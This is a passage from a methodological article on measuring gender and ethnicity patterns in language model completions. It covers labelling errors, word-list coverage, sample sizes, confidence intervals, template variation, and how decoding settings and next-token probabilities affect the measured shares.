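Those probabilities depend on who lives in Florida. By Bayes' rule, the share of Sarahs who are White depends on both how popular the name is among White people and how many White people are in the records. Suppose a model wrote only about White nurses and chose their names as White Floridians do. Fractional counting would still assign part of each Sarah to other groups, so the estimated White share would be below 100%. If models picked names within each group the way Floridians do, this error would pull every estimate towards Florida's own mix, which is 63.9% White, and would have made the excess of White characters look smaller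 than it was.

Models probably don't pick names that way. In the school stories without a struggling classmate, Sarah occurred 11,699 times and Maria, the most common strongly Latin American name, 550 times. Because the models use so few names heavily, the estimate depends a great deal on the Florida figures for those names. The method also ignores the rest of the story, so a Maria who has just moved from Mexico still counts as 72.3% Latin American.

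Shieh and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. Voting restrictions affect who is in the records, Wikipedia probably has too many Anglicised names, and the Florida data counts the two missing groups under larger categories. They also note that the method tends to understate patterns for groups that share many names with White people, as Black Americans do.

### "They" and gendered job titles

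The pronoun "they" can refer to several people, to one person whose gender the writer leaves open, or to one non-binary person. HELM's lists omit it, so a story about a non-binary nurse is counted as having no gender or the gender of another character. Shieh and colleagues put "they" on a non-binary list, which allows such characters to be counted. Before its extra training, however, GPT-3.5 often failed to distinguish singular "they" from plural "they". Even if every "they" were matched to the right person, the list would still count a nurse of unstated gender as non-binary.

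With this list, non-binary characters made up less than 0.5% of characters in stories without a power difference for every model except GPT-3.5, which reached 3.9% in school stories. For models that use "they" more freely, the choice of category would matter much more. It is safer to report "they" separately, and to call a character non-binary only if the text says so. Pronouns also can't show whether a character is transgender, as Shieh and colleagues point out, and their list has no category for someone who uses both "she" and "they".

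In languages where job titles carry gender, the prompt itself can indicate the person's gender. The Italian "L'infermiera ha detto che" refers to a female nurse, while "L'infermiere ha detto che" refers to a male nurse or, in traditional usage, a nurse of any gender. *An Empirical Investigation of Gender Stereotype Representation in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Italian rarely has a neutral form for a job, which complicates the study of stereotypes. A few titles are neutral, such as "insegnante" (teacher), but a study limited to them would be choosing jobs by the form of their titles. Writing "una persona che insegna" (a person who teaches) avoids the title, but "persona" is grammatically feminine, so a feminine adjective later in the text may agree with that noun and not indicate the person's gender.

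A translated English word list would also produce errors in Italian. Speakers often leave out the subject pronoun, and the gender appears in an adjective or participle instead, as in "è stanca" (she is tired). The possessive agrees with the thing possessed, so "sua madre" can mean "his mother" or "her mother". Counting "sua" as "her" would therefore record many men as women.

Reading the texts avoids some of these errors. In *Job Unfair*, Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues (2025) gave nine models job-related sentences in English and Italian and analysed 4,500 completions by hand. The models handled gender-neutral expressions poorly, especially in Italian. Because the prompts varied in how they represented gender, the study mainly shows how models continue a given form, and less which gender they default to. The results suggest that a neutral Italian prompt may not get a neutral continuation.

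### Correcting for wrong labels

Any automatic method mislabels some texts, and the errors do not simply cancel out. Suppose the true female share among labelled texts is *p*, and the program gives the wrong gender with probability *e*, whatever the true gender. The texts it labels female consist of the women it gets right and the men it gets wrong, so the observed share *q* is

q = (1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p)

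Solving for *p* gives the correction:

p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e)

Gadhia and colleagues' study of OLMo 3 provides a realistic value for *e*. They had Flan-T5-XL label each narrative "male", "female" or "none", and tested the labels on 9,600 narratives whose prompts stated the person's gender. The label matched the stated gender in 90.5% of cases, was "none" in 4.0% and the other gender in 5.5%. Among the 96.0% with a gender label, the error rate is 5.5 / 96.0, or 5.7%.

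If the same program finds that 20% of a job's labelled narratives are about women, the corrected share is (0.20 − 0.057) / (1 − 0.114), or about 16%. Symmetric errors always pull the observed share towards 50%, because the program mislabels more texts from the larger group. This makes a skewed model look more balanced than it is. An observed share of 5% would give a negative corrected share, which is impossible, so either the error rate for that job is below 5.7% or the observed share fell below that rate by chance.

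The assumption of symmetry matters a great deal. Let e_F be the error rate for texts about women and e_M the rate for texts about men:

p = (q − e_M) / (1 − e_F − e_M)

Half of the test narratives had a female profile and half a male one. If all the errors had occurred in one half, the error rate there would have been about 11.5%. An observed share of 20% women would then correspond to a true share of about 10% if all the errors were men mislabelled as women, or about 23% if they were all women mislabelled as men. A validation study should therefore report the errors for each gender and preferably for each job.

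Some of the 5.5% may not be labelling errors, because OLMo's narratives may not always have matched the gender in the prompt. Gadhia and colleagues decided against counting pronouns because 15.9% of the narratives in the same test were in the first person and contained no gendered pronouns. But only 4.0% of all narratives were labelled "none", so at least 11.9% had a gender label without a gendered pronoun to support it.

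Flan-T5 may have based its labels on names or on phrases like "as a mother", which would be legitimate. It may also have based them on the job, in which case part of the measured prior would come from Flan-T5 rather than from the model under study. A researcher can test for this by removing names and other cues, but not the job, from some narratives and labelling them again with Flan-T5. The label should then be "none" for both mechanics and nurses.

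### Word lists and selective coverage

Two reasonable word lists can label the same completion differently. "Mrs Lopez, the librarian, locked the door" contains no word from HELM's lists, but Shieh and colleagues' list includes "Mrs". Their list lacks "daughter" and "female", which are both in HELM's. Word lists can also contain small errors that persist for years. HELM took its lists from earlier work, and while the male list includes "males", the female list has "femen" where "females" would be expected. HELM therefore counts one male word and no female words in "two males and two females".

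In their 2021 paper *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno examined how bias measurements depend on the "seed" words chosen to represent a group. Bommasani and Liang cite it among the evidence that bias measures are brittle. HELM follows the recommendation in *Bad Seeds* and prints its word lists in full, and Shieh and colleagues publish theirs because such lists can be volatile. DeepMind's tests of its 2021 model Gopher also gave different results with different gender words. Counting the same completions with a second word list takes little extra work, and the difference between the two results shows how much they depend on the choice of words.

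A longer list usually raises coverage, but the remaining gaps can still bias the result if they affect one group more than another. Let c_F be the coverage of texts about women and c_M the coverage of texts about men. The female share among labelled texts is then

c_F × p / [c_F × p + c_M × (1 − p)]

If c_F and c_M are equal, they cancel and the observed female share is correct even when coverage is low. Now suppose half of a model's mechanics are women, but its completions reveal the gender of 90% of the women and only 60% of the men, perhaps because female mechanics are seen as unusual. The observed female share is then 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. Overall coverage is 75%, but that figure doesn't show that coverage differs by gender.

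Counts of explicit words for ethnicity are especially prone to bias, because English-language writers often mention ethnicity only when a character is not White. If 80% of a model's nurses were White, and the text stated the ethnicity of 1% of the White nurses and 20% of the others, then 1,000 texts about one nurse each would label 8 White nurses and 40 others. A count of ethnic terms would therefore put the White share at 17% instead of 80%.

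Researchers can estimate c_F and c_M by adding the gender to the prompt, as Gadhia and colleagues did for their validation, and checking how often texts about each gender go unlabelled. This assumes that a person's gender is as likely to show in the text when the prompt specifies it as when it doesn't. Stating the gender may well make the model mention it more, so hand-labelling a sample of the unlabelled texts is a useful second check.

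## How many completions are needed

Even if every label is correct, a demographic group's share of the sampled completions will differ by chance from the model's true share, which is the share that infinitely many completions with the same prompt and settings would give. Sampling more completions reduces this error, but not the errors from using only a few prompt templates or occupations, which are larger in many studies.

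### The error of a single share

Suppose a model makes the nurse a woman with probability *p* in each completion. Score a completion 1 if the nurse is a woman and 0 if not. The average score is *p*, and its variance, the average squared distance from *p*, is

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

If the draws are independent, their variances add up, so the number of women in *n* completions has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing that number by *n* to get a share divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the standard error (SE), the typical distance between the sample share and *p*:

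SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

In large samples, the share falls within 1.96 standard errors of *p* about 95% of the time. This distance, the 95% margin, is widest when *p* is 50%.

| Draws | 95% margin if the true share is 50% | 95% margin if the true share is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21.9 points | 9.6 points |
| 100 | 9.8 points | 4.3 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 1.4 points |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point | 0.4 points |

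Halving the margin takes four times as many draws. For the share among gendered completions, only completions with a recognisable gender count towards *n*. With 40% coverage, 1,000 draws leave 400 usable completions, which raises the margin for a share of 50% from 3.1 to 4.9 points. Getting 1,000 usable completions would take 2,500 draws. Kirk and colleagues counted jobs, and lost 10.6% of their completions for prompts that named a group and 19.6% for prompts with a first name because their program found no job title in them. Extra draws do not correct for coverage that differs between groups.

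### Shares near 0% and 100%

The usual 95% interval is the sample share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from the sample share because *p* is unknown. This fails for heavily skewed jobs. If all 20 completions feature a female nurse, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though 20 completions can't prove that the model never writes about a male nurse. If 19 of the 20 feature one, the interval runs from 85% to 105%, although a share can't exceed 100%.

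In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulated data to test such intervals, which take their 1.96 from the central limit theorem (CLT). With 100 observations and true shares spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true share only 92.5% of the time. They miss more often when the true share is near 0% or 100%, as it often is for occupation prompts. With 100 draws and a true share of 95%, the intervals contain the true share about 88% of the time.

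The Wilson interval avoids this by using a different standard error for each candidate value of *p*. It includes every *p* that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the sample share. With *q* for the sample share and *z* for 1.96, the limits are

[ q + z²/(2n) ± z × √( q(1 − q)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

The interval for 20 women in 20 completions is 84% to 100%, and for 19 in 20 it is 76% to 99%. In the invented nurse example, 150 of the 160 gendered completions are women, and the interval is 88.9% to 96.6%. The librarian example has the same share of women but only 80 gendered completions, so its interval is wider, from 86.2% to 97.3%. Neither interval accounts for the completions that showed no gender.

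Bowyer and colleagues found that the Wilson interval performed well even in small samples, as did a simple Bayesian interval based on the initial assumption that all values of *p* are equally likely. Both can be computed in one or two lines of code.

A count of zero puts an upper bound on a group's probability. If that probability is *p*, the chance that the group never appears in 1,000 independent draws is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. A researcher who finds no non-binary nurses in 1,000 completions can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model's rate is below about 0.3%. For *n* draws, the bound is roughly 3/*n*. With 20 draws it is 15%, so a count of zero is little evidence that the group is missing.

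Rare groups need large samples because the relative precision of a small share depends on how many times the group appears. Five appearances in 1,000 completions give an estimate of 0.5%, with a Wilson interval from 0.2% to 1.2%, so the highest plausible rate is more than five times the lowest. Reducing the 95% margin to a fifth of the share requires about 96 appearances, or roughly 19,000 completions for a group that appears 0.5% of the time. Kirk and colleagues dropped jobs that made up less than 0.25% of the completions in a category. For their two baseline prompts, about a man and a woman, this meant fewer than 35 mentions in 14,000 completions. At 35 mentions, the margin is still a third of the estimate.

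Ratios are even more fragile, since a zero in the denominator makes them undefined. Shieh and colleagues calculated the ratio of a name's appearances in subordinate roles to its appearances in dominant ones. In their school stories, Ahmed was the struggling student 134 times and never the star student. To handle such cases, they used Laplace smoothing, which adds a small number to the counts. Adding one would give a ratio of 135 to 1, but adding a different number would change the result. A count of zero is compatible with an expected count of up to about 3, so the data support only a ratio of roughly 45 or more.

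### Detecting a gap between two occupations

Many studies want to know whether two occupations differ, which takes more draws than estimating one share. Suppose the true female shares are 47.5% and 52.5%. The variance of the difference between two independent sample shares is the sum of their variances. At the 5% significance level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 of its standard errors to count as real. For an 80% chance of this happening (a power of 80%), the true gap *d* must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Solving for *n*, the number of draws per occupation, gives

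n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / d²

For a 5-point gap near 50%, the required number is 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 draws for each occupation. With 40% coverage, it rises to about 3,900. The required number falls with the square of the gap, so a 10-point gap needs about 390 draws each and a 20-point gap about 100. With 20 draws each, the gap would have to be about 40 points to be detected, for example between shares of 30% and 70%.

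*evalci* (2026) presents a Python library for comparing language models that includes this calculation. The library can also estimate power by simulation when the two sets of results are correlated.

### Sample sizes in published studies

The table lists the number of completions sampled in several studies, with the 95% margin of error for a share of 50%. The margins assume independent draws and full coverage.

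| Study | One sample consists of | Draws | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadhia and colleagues | Narratives for one occupation, education level, training stage and temperature | 20 | 22 points |
| Chen, Zhan and colleagues | Stories for one occupation | 75 | 11 points |
| Sheng and colleagues | Sentences for one template and group | 100 | 10 points |
| Gadhia and colleagues | All narratives for one occupation | 640 | 3.9 points |
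| Shieh and colleagues | Stories for one prompt and model | 1,000 | 3.1 points |
| *Generating the Modal Worker* | Personas for one occupation from DeepSeek V3.1 | 1,000 | 3.1 points |
| Kirk and colleagues | Sentences for one prompt naming a group | 7,000 | 1.2 points |
| *Generating the Modal Worker* | Personas for one occupation from each of the other three models | 10,000 | 1.0 point |

These numbers are not directly comparable. Sheng and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues name the demographic group in the prompt, so their margins apply to the share of completions with a certain job or kind of description, which is usually far from 50%. Gadhia and colleagues' 640 narratives per occupation cover four training stages, four temperatures and two education levels. Their margin is for an average over all 32 combinations, while a single training stage has 160 narratives per occupation and a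 margin of 7.7 points. They fit a statistical model to all the narratives together, so they don't interpret the 20 narratives from each combination on their own.

The two largest samples are also limited to one prompt wording each. Kirk and colleagues used one sentence pattern for their 7,000 draws per group, and *Generating the Modal Worker* used one template for all its personas. A margin of 1 point therefore applies only to the wording each study used.

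### Dividing draws among templates

Since templates differ in how much they favour each gender, a study that wants to generalise beyond one wording has two sources of error. Suppose the true female share varies between templates with a standard deviation of *s*. For *K* templates chosen at random from the relevant population of prompts, with *n* draws each, the variance of the average share is

s²/K + p(1 − p)/(Kn)

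The first term is template error and the second is draw error. Increasing *n* reduces only the second. The formula slightly overstates the draw error, because draws from templates whose shares vary around *p* have a lower average variance than draws from a template whose share is exactly *p*. The next table uses an invented *s* of 0.15 and an average share of 50%.

| Templates | Draws per template | Total draws | Standard error |
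|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.150 |
| 5 | 400 | 2,000 | 0.068 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 0.019 |

With one template, raising the number of draws from 2,000 to 10,000 barely reduces the standard error. Spreading 2,000 draws over 20 templates cuts it to less than a quarter. For a fixed total number of draws, adding templates always makes the average more precise but each template's result less precise. At 20 draws per template, a researcher could hardly tell which wordings are unusual. About 100 draws for each of 20 or more templates seems a reasonable compromise when a study also reports results by template.

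The same split between two kinds of error appears in tests of ability, with questions in place of templates. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which the questions' true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Sampling four answers per question instead of one halves the variance of the average score, but no number of answers per question can reduce it by more than two thirds.

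Miller also warns against pooling all the answers and treating them as independent. In the example with 20 templates and 100 draws each, pooling gives a standard error of √(0.25/2,000), or 0.011, which is less than a third of the correct 0.035. Computing one share per template and dividing the standard deviation of the 20 shares by √20 accounts for both kinds of error without a separate estimate of *s*. Miller found a similar gap on a reading test with several questions about each passage, where the standard error was 0.44 points before allowing for the grouping and 1.34 points after.

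Whether to include template error in the error bar depends on whether the researcher wants to generalize beyond the templates tested. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates a model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The intervals for the wider population are larger, and two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the population. A researcher who only wants the average over 20 particular templates can likewise drop the first term, but the resulting narrower interval does not apply to other templates.

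The report recommends mixed models, which are regressions that separately estimate the variation between questions and within each question. The models tested averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, but results varied more between questions on one task, while answers to the same question were less consistent on the other. The best division of draws could likewise differ between occupations, so a small pilot study is worth running before choosing *K* and *n*.

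Template error affects comparisons between occupations less if every job is used in every template. A template that raises the female share of both nurses and engineers by 10 points leaves the gap between them unchanged. Suppose *s* is 0.15 for both jobs and the templates' effects on the two jobs have a correlation of 0.8. With 20 templates and 100 draws each, the standard error of the gap is 0.050 if the jobs use different templates and 0.026 if they share them. Detecting a 5-point gap with 80% power would still take about 44 shared templates, or 4,400 draws per job, compared with the earlier figure of 1,570 for a single fixed wording.

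Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found large gains from such pairing when comparing models on the same questions. On a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference was 11 points without pairing and with one answer per problem. It fell to 8 points with pairing, and to between 2 and 4 points when Wang also averaged over repeated answers. Averaging helped because, with pairing, randomness in the answers was typically the larger source of error. For occupations, whether this holds would depend on how similarly the templates affect different jobs.

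### Separate requests and lists

All these formulas assume independent draws. Wang points out that language models are unusually well suited to this because a new request starts with no memory of earlier answers, whereas people can't completely forget theirs. *Generating the Modal Worker* used a separate context window for each persona request so that the model could not balance a new persona against earlier ones.

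A list of 20 nurses from one response isn't equivalent to 20 separate completions, even though it takes fewer requests, because each nurse depends on the ones before. A model might alternate between women and men in a list even if 90% of the nurses it generates separately are women. The estimated share of women would then be 50%, however many lists were drawn. Lists show how a model composes a group of people, which is a legitimate subject but differs from the demographic prior of a single completion. Using only the first nurse in each list doesn't fully solve the problem, because asking for 20 people is a different prompt from asking for one.

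Lists also change the standard error. If any two people in a list of *m* have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the average share is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be with independent draws. With lists of 20 and an *r* of 0.2, the factor is 4.8, so 100 lists containing 2,000 nurses in total give about as much precision as 417 independent draws. If the model balances its lists, *r* is negative and the standard error shrinks, which makes the wrong answer look very precise. A study that uses lists should treat each list as one observation.

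Separate requests may also yield little new information if the temperature is very low, because the model returns nearly the same text each time. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this can change the average. In one of his examples, the model's probability of answering a true-or-false question correctly varies evenly between one third and 1, averaging 67%. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives the likelier answer, and the average rises to 75%. In an occupation test, a template with a 60% female share would become 100% female.

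### Many comparisons and few occupations

A study of 41 occupations can make 820 pairwise comparisons. If no two occupations differed, about 41 of these would still be significant at the 5% level by chance. Two corrections are common, and both begin by sorting the p-values (the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no true difference) from smallest to largest:

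- Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/820, the next with 0.05/819 and so on, and stops at the first that is too large. It keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%.
- The Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the *i*-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × i/820. It accepts every result up to the last one that passes. This limits the expected proportion of false positives among the accepted results to 5%, so it misses fewer real differences.

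Gadhia and colleagues used the second method. In one of their comparisons of writing style, it raised a p-value from 0.039 to 0.065, which made the result non-significant. The correction must include every comparison the researchers ran, so *evalci* applies it to all pairs of models, whichever ones the user later reports.

Stricter thresholds require more draws. Detecting a 5-point gap near 50% at Holm's first threshold would take about 4,700 draws per occupation with a fixed template, three times the number needed for a single comparison. Researchers can avoid much of this increase by choosing a few comparisons in advance.

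For claims about occupations in general, the number of occupations matters more than the number of draws. Suppose a study estimates how far a model's female shares exceed official figures on average, and the excess has a standard deviation of 20 points across occupations. With 41 occupations, the standard error of the average excess is 3.1 points at 10,000 draws per occupation and 3.2 points at 100. Occupations play the same role here as templates did in the earlier formula.

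*Generating the Modal Worker* applies this reasoning to DeepSeek V3.1. Limited access to the model allowed only 1,000 personas per occupation, which the researchers considered enough because their regressions treat each occupation as one data point, however many personas it has.

Error bars across occupations are also valid only if the occupations represent a larger set. The 41 in that study came largely from earlier audits and had at least 50,000 workers each. Gadhia and colleagues chose 15 from 84 candidates, partly based on preliminary results from the same model. Standard errors don't account for this kind of selection, which they acknowledge may favour jobs the model tends to give to women.

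### Current advice on error bars

NIST's draft guidance on testing language models, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors, according to the trade publication Executive Gov. NIST invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026.

Researchers disagree about which interval to use. Miller recommends the standard interval based on 1.96 standard errors, adjusted for groups of related questions, and suggests printing the standard error under each score. Bowyer and colleagues accept this interval for tests with thousands of questions but consider it unsafe below a few hundred. For a single template, there is little reason not to use the Wilson interval, which takes no extra work and nearly matches the standard interval in large samples.

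Choosing an interval is harder with several templates, because the Wilson interval ignores the differences between them. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of grouped questions, even the adjusted standard interval was too narrow in small samples, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups was accurate at every sample size. With templates as the groups, this model draws each template's share from a distribution centred on the overall share. The distribution has a parameter *d* that is larger when the templates are more alike.

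The prior in Bowyer and colleagues' model may not suit occupation prompts. For an overall share of 50%, an *s* of 0.15 corresponds to a *d* of about 10. The prior gives values of *d* above 10 a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and the program searches for plausible values by drawing 10,000 candidates from it. The program would therefore usually try no value above 10, and would tend to overestimate how much the templates differ. A prior that gives larger values of *d* more probability would fix this.

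## How counts relate to the model's probabilities

As a researcher draws more completions, the share that mentions a group approaches a fixed value. That value depends on the decoding settings and on everything the model might write before it indicates the person's gender. It can therefore differ widely from the share implied by the probabilities of "she" and "he" as the next word, even with the same model and prompt.

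### What a share of completions estimates

A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole completion *y* is a product:

P(y | prompt) = P(y₁ | prompt) × P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × P(y₃ | prompt, y₁, y₂) × …

Decoding settings alter every factor. If P_D stands for the probabilities after the program has applied the settings *D*, the chance that a completion mentions group *g* is the sum over all the texts that mention it:

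P_D(g) = Σ (over texts y that mention g) P_D(y | prompt)

This sum has too many terms to compute directly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible texts of just 20 tokens. Sampling avoids this problem because each draw mentions the group with probability P_D(g). The expected share among *n* draws is therefore also P_D(g) for any *n*, which makes the observed share an unbiased estimate. The share among gendered completions is unbiased in the same sense, as long as at least one completion shows a gender.

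A count gives an unbiased estimate only for the sampling settings that produced it. Completions drawn at a temperature of 0.7 estimate what the model writes at 0.7, and drawing more of them does not bring the estimate closer to the model's unmodified distribution, which corresponds to a temperature of 1 with no cut-offs. The length limit is one of these settings, because a text that stops after 20 tokens has fewer chances to mention gender than one that runs to 300.

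To estimate what a product's users read, a researcher needs to sample with the product's own settings. The unmodified distribution is better for comparing models, because the recommended settings differ between models.

### Reading the next-token probabilities

A researcher with access to the model's probabilities can compare them directly instead of sampling completions. After "The nurse said that", for example, the researcher can compare the probabilities the model assigns to "she" and "he". For a given prompt, this comparison takes one pass through the model and has no sampling error. *Textual Entailment is not a Better Bias Metric than Token Probability* (2025) classifies such tests as probability-based metrics, in contrast to generation-based metrics, which score the text a model produces.

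A word's probability is usually split across several tokens, because "she", "She" and the same words with a leading space are separate tokens. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) adds up the probabilities of four such versions of each word. The paper notes that this sum still misses other grammatical ways to continue the sentence. This omission mattered little in its tests, where the prompt implied a short list of answers and instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on them. It could matter more for a prompt like "The nurse said that", which doesn't imply such a list.

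OpenAI measured GPT-3 in this way in 2020. Its researchers gave the model prompts such as "The detective was a" and compared the probabilities of male words like "man" with those of female words like "woman". Of 388 occupations, 83% leaned male. Bankers, legislators, masons and sheriffs leaned heavily male, while midwives, nurses, receptionists and housekeepers leaned female. To express the size of the lean, the researchers averaged the log of the ratio over all *n* occupations:

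mean log ratio = (1/n) × Σ log [ P(female words | prompt) / P(male words | prompt) ]

A negative value means that male words are more likely. The mean was −1.11, which with natural logs gives a ratio of 0.33, or odds of about 1 to 3 for female against male words. When the prompt began "The competent detective", the mean fell to −2.14, or odds of 1 to 8.5. With "incompetent" it was −1.15, or 1 to 3.2, almost the same as with no adjective. The shift therefore did not come merely from adding an adjective, but one pair of words is weak evidence about how GPT-3 treats competence in general.

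DeepMind soon ran similar tests on Gopher, as did Microsoft and Nvidia on Megatron-Turing NLG. The table gives the results for the prompt without an adjective.

| Model | Occupations | Gender words | Leaning male | Mean log ratio | Odds, female to male |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 388 | "man", "male", "woman", "female" and similar | 83% | −1.11 | 1 to 3.0 |
| Gopher (2021) | 76 | Long lists, including "guy", "bride" and "mother" | 66% | −0.31 | 1 to 1.4 |
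| Megatron-Turing NLG (2022) | 323 | "man", "male", "woman", "female" | 78% | −0.77 | 1 to 2.2 |

The mean log ratio of −0.31, which DeepMind did not publish, follows from two averages that it did, −0.74 for the occupations that leaned male and 0.52 for the 34% that leaned female. DeepMind summarized its results with the average absolute log ratio, so that male and female leanings would not cancel out.

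The table doesn't show that models became less biased after 2020. The developers of Megatron-Turing NLG warned that their figures were not directly comparable with GPT-3's, because the occupations and the template differed. Gopher's measured bias was substantially lower when DeepMind used only "male" and "female" as the gender words than when it used the long lists. Bias also fell slightly as the Gopher models grew larger when the prompt used "was", but not when it used "is". All three tests are now dated, and they used models trained only to continue text.

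### Log ratios and shares

GPT-3's odds of 1 to 3 would mean that a quarter of its workers were women if every occupation had a log ratio of −1.11. But if half the occupations had a log ratio of −4.00 and the other half 1.78, the mean would still be −1.11, while the female share would be 2% in the first half and 86% in the second, for an average of 44%. A mean log ratio gives a lot of weight to extreme occupations, because lowering the female share from 2% to 0.2% changes the log ratio far more than it changes the share.

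The ratio also doesn't show how likely the gender words are. Probabilities of 0.1 for "woman" and 0.3 for "man" give the same ratio as 0.001 and 0.003. In the second case, 99.6% of completions would continue with something else, such as "a veteran of the force" or "a bit late", so the test would describe output that readers rarely see. This is the coverage problem at a single position in the text. A study that uses the model's probabilities should therefore report the total probability of the words it compares.

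### Why counts give a different answer

A next-token measurement uses the probabilities of a few words at one position, while a count over sampled completions also includes later signs of gender, such as a pronoun in the second sentence, a name in the third or "Mrs" in the fourth. In an invented example, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" 20% of the time, "he" 5% and "the" 75%. In the completions that begin with "the", the nurse turns out to be a woman in 30%, a man in 30%, and of unstated gender in 40%.

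| How gender appears | Female | Male | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first token | 20% | 5% | – |
| Later, after "the" | 22.5% | 22.5% | 30% |
| Total | 42.5% | 27.5% | 30% |

The female share is 80% (20 of 25) by the next-token reading and 61% (42.5 of 70) by the count. Each figure is exact for what it measures. They differ because only a third of the gendered texts start with a pronoun, and in this model those texts are more often female than the rest.

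In *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues compared the two approaches on a related problem, misgendering, where a model uses the wrong pronoun for someone whose pronoun the prompt has already given. They converted three existing datasets so that each had a probability version and a generation version. The model's answer is the pronoun that makes the whole sentence most likely in the probability version, and the first pronoun in a sampled completion in the generation version. Across six open models, the two versions disagreed on 20.2% of items.

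Part of that disagreement arises because the design compares the most likely pronoun with a single random draw. A model that gives the correct pronoun an 85% chance every time would always pass the probability version and would fail the sampled version 15% of the time. Two estimates of the same share would probably differ less. The researchers also read 2,400 completions and found some that avoided pronouns or added other gendered words, which neither automatic test detects.

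Gao and Kreiss also compared counted choices with token probabilities, using six chat models that had to pick pronouns for people with certain physical traits. The counts tended to show more bias than the probabilities. The study used the decoding settings that each model's developer recommends. Settings that favour the most likely tokens would produce this pattern, so the gap may come more from decoding than from any difference between probabilities and text.

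Restricting the answers can change the conclusion. In *Analyzing Occupational Distribution Representation in Japanese Language Models*, Ibaraki, Wu and colleagues (2024) prompted in the reverse direction, from a Japanese first name to a job. In one version, they forced the models to choose among 257 occupations from the Japanese census and computed a probability for each. They concluded that models can link names to jobs held mostly by people of the matching gender, although the best model and prompt scored only 0.64, where guessing would score about 0.5. In the other version, they let the models write freely and took the first noun. The Japanese models repeatedly gave a small set of stereotyped jobs, and several models produced no job at all, even though the forced version had assigned them a probability for every occupation. The multilingual model mBERT gave "voice" for three of the six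 names shown in the paper.

### How decoding settings change the share

For a choice between two tokens, dividing the scores by the temperature also divides the log odds by the temperature. If the model gives "she" 70% and "he" 30%, the shares change with temperature as follows.

| Temperature | "she" | "he" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
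| 0.2 | 99% | 1% |

Sampling temperature can change the log ratio as much as the prompt's wording does. If a single pair of words had GPT-3's average log ratio of −1.11, a temperature of 0.5 would double it to −2.22. Adding the word "competent" to the prompt moved the average about as far.

A temperature below 1 also tends to reduce a group's share when its probability is spread over many words. Suppose a model is about to choose a nurse's first name, and each name is one token. One name that is common among White people has a probability of 20%, and ten names that are common among Hispanic people have 3% each, or 30% together. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability separately, which leaves 0.04 for the one name and 10 × 0.0009 = 0.009 for the ten. After rescaling, the Hispanic share of these eleven names falls from 60% to 18%. Estimates of ethnicity from names are therefore more sensitive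 to temperature than estimates of gender from two or three pronouns.

Cut-offs can remove a group entirely, and they interact with temperature. Suppose the model gives "she" 85% and "he" 15% at some position. A top-p threshold of 0.9 alone keeps both words, because "she" falls short of 90%. A temperature of 0.7 raises "she" to 92% and lowers "he" to 8%. If the program applies the temperature before the threshold, as many do, "she" reaches 90% by itself and the threshold removes "he". A researcher could then draw 1,000 completions, never see "he" at that position, and correctly conclude that its rate under those settings is below 0.3%, even though the model's own probability for it is 15%.

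The simple rule for two tokens doesn't extend to whole texts, because the program applies the temperature at every step and not to the finished completion. In the invented nurse example, the female share among gendered texts is 61% at a temperature of 1. If a temperature of 0.5 acted on the finished texts, it would raise the share to 70%. Applied at each step, it has the opposite effect:

- At the first token, "the" was already the likeliest choice and rises from 75% to 93%. "She" falls from 20% to 7% and "he" from 5% to 0.4%.
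- Later in the text, women and men remain equally likely, at 26% each, and the nurse's gender stays open in the other 47% of cases.
- In total, 31% of the texts now have a female nurse and 25% a male one, which gives a female share of 56%.

Lowering the temperature moved the count towards balance because it led most of the texts away from the opening in which women predominated. The same change would have raised a next-token reading from 80% to 94%. The two methods can therefore differ even in the direction in which a setting appears to move the prior.

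A researcher who knows the probability of every sampled token can partly correct for the sampling settings by weighting each text by P(y) / P_D(y), its unmodified probability divided by its probability under the settings. For temperature, the weighted average is an unbiased estimate for the unmodified distribution, although in long texts the weights vary so much that a few completions can dominate the result. Weighting can't correct for a cut-off, because the excluded texts never appear in the sample. Sampling at a temperature of 1 without cut-offs is much simpler where the model allows it.

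### Averaging probabilities over sampled texts

Counting and reading can be combined. The program samples text in the usual way until it draws a pronoun for the nurse. Instead of recording which pronoun came up, the researcher goes back one step and records how likely "she" was at that position, compared with "he":

r = P(she) / [ P(she) + P(he) ]

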